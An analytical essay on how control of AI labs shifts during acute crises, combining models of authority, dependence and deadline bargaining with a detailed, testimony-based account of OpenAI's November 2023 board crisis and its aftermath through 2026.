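# How AI lab governance changes in an acute crisis, and who holds control afterward

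## Who controls an AI lab, and how a deadline shifts control

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their charters and bylaws, together with corporate law, determine who may dismiss the chief executive, spend money, sell the company or release a product. These rules are a fair guide to what happens in ordinary times, but a much worse one in an acute crisis. An acute crisis is an event that forces decisions about control within hours to weeks, before ordinary procedures can run. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and lost control of the company within five days.

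Economists, sociologists and lawyers studied the gap between legal rights and actual control long before AI labs existed. Much of what they found is that control depends on who needs whom, and how soon.

### The parties and what each can withhold

The board of directors has the broadest legal power. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, usually by majority vote, and they approve budgets, large contracts and new shares. They can also block a merger, which legally requires a board vote. But most directors work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes through the executive they supervise.

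A chief executive acts on authority that the board has delegated and can take back. They sign contracts, direct the staff and talk to investors and suppliers every day. That gives them information and relationships that they can withhold from the board. If the staff are loyal, the chief executive can also withhold a good part of the workforce.

Shareholders have less legal power than outsiders tend to assume. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) notes that shareholders elect directors and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter, while directors have wide powers over the rest. Shareholders' practical leverage comes from deciding whether to invest in the next funding round. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors commonly choose their own successors. This makes the board hard to remove lawfully, but it also leaves the board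 without an owner to support it.

Employees have no vote as employees, but they can leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can resign and join a rival right away. One resignation is an inconvenience, but if several hundred people left at once, the lab would lose knowledge about training and running its models that is not fully written down anywhere.

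Compute, the chips and data centres that labs use to train and run AI models, comes from a few cloud companies and chipmakers. A supplier must deliver what its contract promises, but it has no duty to do more, such as finding extra capacity before a launch or giving a customer who is short of cash a few more weeks to pay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large make each side depend on the other, because a supplier that has built data centres for one customer stands to lose a great deal if that customer fails. Some suppliers are also shareholders, as Microsoft is in OpenAI and Amazon and Google are in Anthropic.

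Governments also have some control over a lab because they can withhold legal permission. They can legislate, investigate, license exports and block mergers, and they can stop buying the lab's products. But their authority ends at their borders, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations.

Any of these parties is a resource holder if it can supply or withhold something the lab needs to survive: cash, compute, skilled staff or legal permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody is currently in a position to say no. By their demanding standard, someone must have the information, authority, independence and time to step in while doing so can still change the outcome. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and investors mostly reward speed. Their argument is largely right about outsiders'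 formal rights, but it understates informal power. A cloud company can stop a lab by refusing it credit, and several hundred engineers can do so by refusing to work, although no charter gives either group a veto. This power is crude, and those who hold it may use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The right to decide and control over what is decided

Aghion and Tirole call the legal right to make a decision formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Their explanation for the gap between the two is information. Take a board as the principal and the management as its agent, which is one of their own examples. The agent looks for projects and learns what they are worth with probability *e*. The principal makes her own enquiries and learns with probability *E*. Both efforts are costly. A principal who has learned the facts picks her favourite project, worth *B*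 to her. One who hasn't does best to approve whatever the agent suggests, because a blind choice could be far worse. She then gets only *αB* on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's favourite suits her. Before subtracting the cost of her enquiries, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9. If the board has a 50% chance of finding out what it needs to know, its expected payoff is 77, and management's choice goes through 45% of the time. If the board's chance falls to 10%, with management's effort and the bylaws unchanged, its expected payoff falls to 58.6 and management's choice goes through 81% of the time.

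The same paper also models a project with a fixed end date, after which it has no value. The principal can start investigating only once the proposal has arrived, so each day of checking costs a day's profit. She should keep checking only while the chance of learning something that day, multiplied by what she could still gain from overruling the agent, exceeds that day's lost profit. An earlier end date reduces the possible gain but not the daily cost. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the more urgent the decision, the more likely the principal is to rubber-stamp the proposal.

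A simplified version shows roughly how large the effect is. It ignores interest and assumes that the board has the same chance *h* of finding out the truth on each day it looks. Checking is worthwhile only if *h*(1 − *α*)*T* is greater than *α*, where *T* is the number of days the project has left. With *α* at 0.6 and *h* at one in ten, the threshold is fifteen days. If fewer days remain, a rational board does best to sign at once, even if it is neither lazy nor intimidated.

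The agent can exploit this. Aghion and Tirole observe that an agent whose project would not suit the principal might hold the proposal back, since a late proposal is more likely to escape a veto. They add that a principal who knows this will treat lateness as a warning. Directors who get involved only when the papers arrive are usually too late to do anything but approve them.

Information explains why some boards approve proposals without scrutiny, but not why a board that reaches its own decision and acts on it may then be unable to enforce it. In the basic model, the subordinate never has a reason to quit, because the superior's decisions never leave either side worse off in expectation. The paper's version with "contingent delegation" comes closer. The principal leaves the agent in control but can take control back at a cost *c*, such as a golden parachute, and does so only when the gain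 exceeds *c*. At an AI lab, *c* might include losing most of the research staff, and the board may not learn how large it is until after it has acted.

### Power as the other side of dependence

The size of that cost depends on how badly the lab needs the people it is crossing. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and treats it as equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. On this account, power is a property of a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Power can also go unnoticed for years, because it shows only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse.

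A deadline increases a lab's dependence on its current suppliers by putting the alternatives out of reach. A lab that falls out with its cloud supplier can find another one given a year, but it cannot move its models over a weekend. Emerson insists that any assessment of dependence include what it takes to switch to an alternative, and in a crisis the largest part of that is the delay.

He also lists four ways the weaker party can restore some balance. It can learn to want the thing less, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship (for instance by granting it status), or form a coalition that cuts off the stronger party's alternatives. A lab has to line up a second supplier in calm times because the contracts and engineering take months, but a coalition can form in an evening. An employer who could easily replace one engineer can't do the same when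 all of them sign the same letter.

Emerson based the theory mainly on research into small groups, and he left exactly how want and availability combine to be settled by experiment. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to whole firms in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. In their account, power also depends on how much discretion the holder has over the resource, so a supplier under a binding contract has less power than one who is free to choose.

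That discretion is central to the account of financial crises in *Towards a Legal Theory of Finance* (Pistor 2013), which draws largely on the crash of 2008. Finance consists of enforceable promises, and the system collapses if everyone enforces them on the same day, so in a crisis someone relaxes the rules for some of the participants. Pistor argues that power lies with those who can support others but have no legal duty to do so. Because they are free to refuse, they can attach conditions or choose whom to save, which someone obliged to pay cannot do.

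By her account, the investment bank Goldman Sachs propped up its rival Bear Stearns in 2008 by guaranteeing, for a fee, what Bear owed on derivatives contracts. Goldman stopped a few days before Bear collapsed, when it began to fear for itself, and faced no liability because it had owed Bear nothing. That left the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which cannot run out of dollars because it can create them. The rules were more flexible for borrowers closer to the centre of the financial system. The Federal Reserve later set up emergency lending for the big dealers first and for lenders to ordinary consumers last, while homeowners who missed payments faced foreclosure as the law prescribed.

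Pistor builds the theory from observed cases and leaves systematic testing to others. Only part of it applies to AI. Nobody can create compute the way a central bank creates money, and every private rescuer of a lab is in Goldman's position, able to help only until doing so puts itself at risk. The difference between owing help and choosing to give it still applies. A lab with a signed contract for next month's chips can go to court if they don't arrive, but it has to negotiate if it needs a favour by Sunday night.

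### What threat does to judgement

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that people tend not to behave sensibly under threat, an effect they called threat rigidity. When an organisation's vital interests are in danger, its members take in less information through fewer channels, influence shifts to fewer people higher up, and the organisation relies on the response it knows best. Driskell and Salas later described the claim that influence centralises as one of the most frequently cited propositions in the literature on organisations.

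Threat rigidity theory is widely cited, but that doesn't mean it is well supported. According to Psych Safety's summary for practitioners, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, the 1981 paper by Staw and his colleagues based its argument on earlier studies and collected no new data, and most of its evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the four decades since and found that researchers had invoked the theory widely and often loosely, and had yet to work out its limits.

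Newer evidence is patchy. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) reports that 95 Scandinavian managers in an online experiment were more willing to take risks when they faced possible gains than when they faced losses, which fits threat rigidity. The experiment built on an earlier study of Norwegian firms after the 2008 financial crisis, which had found the reverse, that firms were more likely to change their business model under threat. Neither result is directly about who makes the decisions. The research surveyed in *Healthcare organizations in crisis context* links centralised authority with severe crises and early phases, and decentralised authority with milder crises and later phases.

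Centralising control in a crisis may not help. In *Turbulence, firm decentralization and growth in bad times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017) used US administrative records and data from ten OECD countries to compare firms that had delegated more power to local plant managers before the Great Recession with firms that had kept it at headquarters. In the sectors that the recession hit hardest, the firms that had delegated did better. They suggest that local knowledge and quick action are worth more in turbulent times. However, they acknowledge in the version published in 2021 that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many settings, and a plant manager dealing with falling orders is in a very different situation from a lab's board facing a staff revolt.

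In 1981, Staw and his co-authors predicted that control tightens when a group blames an outside source for a threat and believes it can win. If the group blames itself or expects to lose, they expected cohesion to fall, leaders to lose control and members to dissent openly. *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance* applies this to senior executives, classing turnover and violent conflict within the team as internal threats, and market competition or natural disasters as external ones. On this reading, a government order against a lab should rally the staff around its chief executive, while a fight between the board and the chief executive should weaken everyone's control.

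### Two models of bargaining against a clock

A deadline hurts one side in a negotiation more than the other, and it changes what each side would have if the talks failed. Bargaining theory has a separate model for each effect.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and each loses a fixed amount for every round without agreement. Suppose a lab's board and a compute supplier are dividing control of the lab, worth 100. Each day of deadlock, the board loses 10 as customers and staff leave, and the supplier loses 1.

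Suppose the board hopes to get 60 on a day when it makes the offer. The day before, when the supplier proposes, it need only offer 50, because waiting for the 60 would cost the board 10. The day before that, the board proposes. The supplier could get 50 by waiting, less its own waiting cost of 1, so the board must offer 49 and keeps 51. The same reasoning reduces 51 to 42, then 33, and so on. The only share the board can sustain is 1 when it makes the opening offer, and nothing when the supplier does. Both sides can foresee this, so the threat of deadlock is enough to make them settle on the first day.

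The result is extreme because the costs of delay are fixed. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of delay reduces the deal's value by a percentage. If that percentage is 10% for the board and 1% for the supplier, a board that makes the opening offer gets about 9 out of 100. That is more than the 1 it gets with fixed costs, but the supplier still gets about 91.

John Nash's older model, from 1950, ignores the sequence of offers and looks at fallbacks, a fallback being what a party still has if nobody reaches an agreement. Each side gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, which is whatever remains of the prize after subtracting both fallbacks. For a prize of 100 the board's share works out at

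50 + (board's fallback − supplier's fallback) / 2.

Suppose a lab's board and its supplier are negotiating over a weekend, and each side's fallback is scored by how well it would do without a deal. On Friday the board's fallback is worth 40, because it could carry on alone tolerably well with an interim chief executive ready, some cash, and staff at their desks. The supplier's is worth 20, because it would have an unhappy customer and some idle data centres. By Sunday most of the staff have said they will leave, and the supplier has offered to hire them, so the board's fallback has fallen to 5 and the supplier's has risen to 60.

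| | Board's fallback | Supplier's fallback | Surplus | Board gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Sunday | 5 | 60 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

The board has lost 37.5 points in two days, although its formal authority, including its power to hire and dismiss, is unchanged. Damage to its own position accounts for 17.5 points of the loss. The other 20 come from the improvement in the supplier's position, which a board busy with its own troubles could easily overlook.

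### What the models leave out

Legitimacy is missing from both. People often obey a decision because the proper body made it, and Emerson treats authority as power that a group has made legitimate and attached to a role. A supplier with every practical advantage may still need the old directors to vote in the new ones, because otherwise a court could undo the settlement. Nash's formula captures a little of this, since it gives the board 22.5 rather than 5, but the even split of the surplus is an assumption. Only actual cases can show how much lawful approval is worth under a deadline.

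Both models also assume that each side knows the other's position, but in practice people bluff. Signing a letter that threatens resignation is much easier than resigning, and nobody finds out how many signatories meant it until the deadline has passed. A supplier's offer to hire everyone may also be a bluff. The board has to guess which commitments are real, and this guess matters because of the deadline, which also leaves no time to check it.

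The invented weekend also has only two players, while a real lab has at least six kinds. The supplier's fallback of 60 exists only if the staff would come, and the staff's threat to leave is believable only if someone would employ them. Neither has much leverage alone, but together they can take the company away from its board. A board that could strike a separate bargain with either of them early on would therefore face a different bargaining problem. Aghion and Tirole also mention the opposite danger, that when several principals share authority, an agent may be able to play them off against one another.

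Finally, the players in these models do not make mistakes. They work out the right terms and agree to them immediately, which fits poorly with crises that run for days through failed talks and reversed announcements. Directors misjudge their fallback options and, if Staw and his co-authors are even partly right, consult fewer people just when they need more advice. That is one argument for emergency bylaws, which a company adopts beforehand, while there is still time to consult others, and which apply only during a defined emergency.

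## OpenAI, November 2023: the five days in which the board lost

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. At the time, little was public beyond a terse announcement, leaks and social media posts. Much better evidence came out in 2025 and 2026 through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. By then, most of the main participants had testified under oath, and their private messages were in the court record.

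### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the subsidiary's commercial success, or even its survival. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

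Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied its compute. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that the 2019 investment gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, so it could veto such decisions alone. But it had no seat on the board, and none of the rights GeekWire lists concerned the choice of chief executive. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman without Microsoft's approval, though they needed it to merge OpenAI with another company.

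Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that investing in OpenAI had been a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. In April 2022 he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the partnership with IBM that gave Microsoft its start, after which Microsoft outgrew IBM.

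OpenAI's employees had a more immediate financial interest. When the board acted, Thrive, a venture capital firm founded by Josh Kushner, was close to completing a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars.

### The case against Altman

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had not proposed it because it wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but a series of departures from the board changed that. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

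The three outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a memo about Brockman and a 52-page memo about Altman, which began by alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent the Altman memo only to those three directors, by disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Many of the complaints were about the board's ability to supervise. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied in a court filing that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a more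 specific charge, that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley went further in her deposition and spoke of a "culture of lying" in the company, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial.

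No single act prompted the dismissal. Toner told the court that the directors' phrase was "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). Her testimony undercuts the theories about a single hidden event that spread that weekend, and it helps explain why the board found its decision so hard to justify. A pattern is harder to explain than a single offense such as theft, because it takes many examples and witnesses willing to confirm them.

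The board had done little to check the examples it had. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. In his memo, he suggested people the directors might want to speak to, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Asked why he hadn't approached those people himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

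### Friday: fifteen minutes' notice

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, named Murati interim CEO and told her that night, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Scott wrote that she sounded as if "she had been run over by a truck".

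At noon in California, Sutskever read Altman a short statement over a video call. OpenAI announced the firing immediately and, on legal advice, gave only one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

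The first press accounts, such as *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), introduced Murati simply as the interim replacement. The trial evidence shows that she had supplied much of the material against Altman and had less than a day to prepare for his job.

The board was in its strongest position on Friday afternoon. It had an interim chief executive, a cloud contract and almost all of its staff, while Altman had his reputation and contacts but no company. The board could still have published examples to support its decision to fire him, confided in Microsoft or offered him a negotiated exit.

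Nadella tried to find out what had happened. "I couldn't get anything out of anybody," he said later. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who also sat on Microsoft's board, called around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither.

Within hours, without waiting for an explanation, Thrive put its investment on hold and suggested that the deal, and with it the employees' payouts, would go ahead only if Altman returned. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner said. Employees with no strong view of Altman, who had previously had little reason to take sides, now stood to lose a large sum if the board prevailed.

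### Saturday: Microsoft prepares an alternative

Altman had flown back to San Francisco on the day of his dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, with lawyers, investors and a crisis publicist. He has since maintained that he was going to accept the decision until others persuaded him to fight. thezvi argues in *OpenAI #16* that the reporting does not support this account. The operation came together quickly enough to make that scepticism reasonable, though advisers can move quickly for someone who is still undecided.

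The board was talking to Altman by Saturday morning. When Nadella texted him at 7:42, Altman replied that he was on a call with the directors. Nadella wrote that he had one idea and asked Altman to call when he was done.

That evening Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the Washington state registry opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, which would cover their pay and replace the equity they had not yet earned. In testimony reported by The American Bazaar, Nadella said that the backup plan existed within 24 hours of the firing.

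The plan gave Altman somewhere to go and gave the staff a way to recover what they might lose if Thrive pulled out. It improved Microsoft's fallback less than the size of the offer might suggest. Microsoft still wanted OpenAI to survive, and Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", though the worst outcome would have been their joining competitors.

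The board's alternative to a deal was now getting worse with every hour of delay. The board could hold out with Murati in charge, bring Altman back on conditions, or look for other people to run the company, which it briefly explored with a direct rival.

### The merger with Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led it. Sutskever testified that on a board call that Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A call with both Amodeis followed. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very soon after they began. Drew's article on the testimony, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, led with Anthropic's excitement.

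Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the idea of merging with Anthropic, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had made the call happen and disagreed that the others had favoured a merger. The same article says Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested it, but in the transcript he says he doesn't know whether she approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her. The call itself is not in dispute, but Sutskever's account of how the other directors felt about it rests on his memory two years later.

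A merger would have given the board experienced leaders who did not depend on Altman, which it badly needed. But staff might still have left for Microsoft, and the merger would have been slow and subject to Microsoft's approval rights. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but the Marketing AI Institute suggests they probably lay in the two companies' investor agreements. If so, Microsoft could have blocked the merger by formal right, without using informal pressure.

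### Sunday: a second interim chief executive

By Sunday morning Microsoft was still working out for itself why the board had fired Altman. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told colleagues that "our best understanding" was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss. This was partly true, but it treated a decision by four directors as a quarrel between two colleagues. The board had given Microsoft no better explanation.

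At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the board's duty, at least if the directors thought Altman's leadership dangerous enough. It also made the threat of mass resignation less frightening, because the board might be able to accept the outcome. But it was a terrible way to win over the executives whose help the board needed. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in this case his answer was "definitely 'No'".

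Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. By then Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive when it fired Altman, had used that position to rehire him. She told Altman that D'Angelo knew.

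Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati answered that they were convinced he had to go and wanted a new chief executive that night. Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps", and worried that the directors were preparing lawsuits against him. Murati told him the board had found a "rando twitch guy". This was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

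The board also issued a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision". It accused Altman of a lack of transparency that had undermined its ability to supervise the company, and again gave no example. Murati refused to sign the statement. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. The published times of the night's messages and announcements conflict slightly, so the exact order of these last steps is uncertain.

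By appointing Shear, the board got a chief executive who was not openly working for Altman's return, but the staff did not know him, and the board lost what remained of Murati's cooperation. Nadella's public offer changed the staff's position more, because anyone at OpenAI could now weigh joining the new subsidiary against staying. On Saturday only a few people had known about that plan.

### Monday: the staff letter

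More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". They also accused the board of replacing Murati, the first signatory, "against the best interests of the company".

It is hard to know how many of the signatories would have left, and some employees who hesitated to sign received pleading calls and messages from colleagues. But if even a third of the signatories had left, and they included the senior researchers, OpenAI would have been badly damaged wherever they went. Murati did not assume that everyone would go to Microsoft. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement to hold the team together, because she was afraid of losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google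 DeepMind and Musk, who had started a rival lab.

Sutskever signed too. He testified that he believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Fortune's report of the trial gives the same reason. He denied having been worried about his own shares. Brockman's wife, Anna, had also begged him at the office to reconsider.

The directors who had not signed the letter still held a legal majority after Sutskever changed his mind. With Altman and Brockman off the board, they were three of the four remaining directors, and they could have kept Shear, rejected the letter and stayed in office. Altman had asked Murati overnight whether it was time to send the letter, and she had told him it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Yet early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

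The three were quickly losing what control they had left. OpenAI would still exist legally and keep its contracts, but it might lose the people who knew how to build its next model. Its existing technology did not give them much leverage over Microsoft, which had held a commercial licence to it since 2019. Toner later described the choice as either undoing the firing ("Control Z") or watching the company fall apart.

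On Monday, before the dispute was settled, Nadella told interviewers that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance, according to Jones's *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (2023).

### Tuesday: what the board's consent was worth

On Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the new board. Shear talked to the remaining directors while Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella wrote "No". Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, whose name appears in an unredacted version of the messages covered by GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

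At the time, Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat on the board, which was true but did not reveal how much Microsoft was doing to influence who got one. Nadella told the court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He was formally right, but Altman was asking whether Microsoft could "live with" a proposed board while Microsoft had an open offer to hire most of OpenAI's employees.

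Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, former Facebook chief technology officer Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was too mercurial and the arrangement "too risky". Altman disliked it too, but wrote, "i want to save this", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation of the allegations against Altman, and on a board independent enough to oversee it. The settlement did not restore Altman's board seat, but he rejoined the board in 2024.

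The board won these concessions because it still had legal authority after losing almost all its other leverage. Altman had the staff and Microsoft behind him, but restoring him at OpenAI, rather than rebuilding the company inside Microsoft, required the directors' signatures. In return, they kept one director on the board and got an investigation and a temporary limit on Altman's role. It was less clear how independent the investigation's overseers would be. Altman had proposed to Nadella that Taylor handle the investigation, and McCauley testified that when the board had earlier considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman.

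### Would the investors and staff have won anyway?

One explanation for the outcome is that the board could not have won. OpenAI needed money, compute and researchers, and within four days the people who controlled these wanted Altman back. Thrive acted within hours and Microsoft had its alternative ready by Saturday night, before either had a detailed account of what Altman was alleged to have done. Employees had a financial reason to side with Thrive and Microsoft whether or not the allegations were true.

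Later events offer some support for this. Altman remained chief executive after Toner gave her first long public explanation, in a podcast six months after the dismissal (Fortune, 2024), and after the trial made far more evidence public two years after the podcast. This is weak evidence about 2023, because many of his critics had left in the meantime, and a disclosure made after everyone has settled under a restored chief executive is unlikely to have the effect it would have had on the first afternoon.

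The explanation also makes the winning side look more solid than it was. Microsoft was considering a $25 billion rescue that it did not want, and it could not be sure the best researchers would come. Microsoft and the staff needed each other, but on Friday they had not yet joined forces. They did so over the weekend, while the board gave its potential allies almost nothing they could use to oppose the coalition.

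### The cost of going in unprepared

The other explanation is that the directors lost because they prepared poorly. Journalists said so almost at once, and by Tuesday morning MacLellan (2023) was describing the affair as a massively bungled firing. At the trial, Nadella called it "amateur city". According to Courthouse News, he testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that he could not get clear answers afterwards either. Nadella had an interest in blaming the board, but the testimony of Sutskever, one of the four people who made the decision, supports much of the criticism.

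The directors had also badly misjudged the staff. Hagey reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer, but he corrected this under oath, saying that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Either expectation was a poor basis for planning. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board took back control without finding out what it would lose by doing so.

Murati's conduct is the strongest evidence for this explanation. She supplied much of the board's case and was its chosen successor, and employees trusted her. Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she showed no interest in telling her team how much her own concerns had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost her board seat in the affair and is hardly a neutral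 witness. Murati has said that the board asked for feedback and that everything she told it was accurate. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, the fault still lies largely with the board, because four directors risked the company by relying on Murati's public support without securing it first.

This also helps explain the board's silence. The most persuasive examples came from Murati's screenshots and conversations, so publishing them would probably have exposed her as the main witness. The board's lawyers also wanted to say as little as possible.

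There is a serious defence of how the directors acted. Every extra person they consulted might have warned Altman, and they had reason to fear what he would do. Sutskever testified that in October 2023 he and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and that he supported the idea at least at one point. The discussion followed an article by Toner that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Dismissing Altman took four votes out of six. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the directors who wanted him out would have been one vote short. A slower, more thorough process could easily have ended without a decision.

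But secrecy does not excuse all of the directors' lack of preparation. They could have settled on a few documented examples without telling anyone new. They could have asked Murati for a firm commitment before they signed, or had an outside candidate like Shear ready on Friday instead of Sunday. They might also have waited for the share sale to close, so that employees would not have to choose between the board and their payout, although no one has testified that the directors considered this.

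Poor preparation better explains how quickly and completely the board lost, though a well-prepared board might also have lost. Thrive could still have withheld money, and Microsoft could still have offered people jobs. But if Murati had openly supported the board and it had given some of its reasons publicly, the staff would probably have been divided on Monday, making Microsoft's offer much less of a threat. The most likely result would have been a harder negotiation, in which Altman either left on agreed terms or came back under directors he had less say in choosing.

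## Who held OpenAI after the crisis, 2023 to 2026

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board within four months of the settlement, and within two years OpenAI had turned its for-profit arm into a company with ordinary shares. Control over a company includes at least the power to appoint directors, the power to veto their decisions, and ownership of the shares. At OpenAI, the same people no longer hold all three. Microsoft, other investors and employees together own more than three-quarters of the business but appoint none of its directors.

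### Three directors and an observer

The settlement left a board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only member kept from the previous board. Taylor and D'Angelo had business ties to OpenAI. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* notes that Taylor's start-up Sierra and D'Angelo's company Quora both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology.

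The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, so those three, or people they picked, have chosen everyone who has joined since. This is why the names on the list that Altman and Microsoft discussed on the last day of the crisis mattered so much.

Microsoft also got a non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings and read board papers. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made good progress. At the time, competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining its ties to OpenAI. Microsoft lost little by giving up the seat, since its leverage during the crisis had not depended on having someone at board meetings.

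### What WilmerHale looked into, and what OpenAI published

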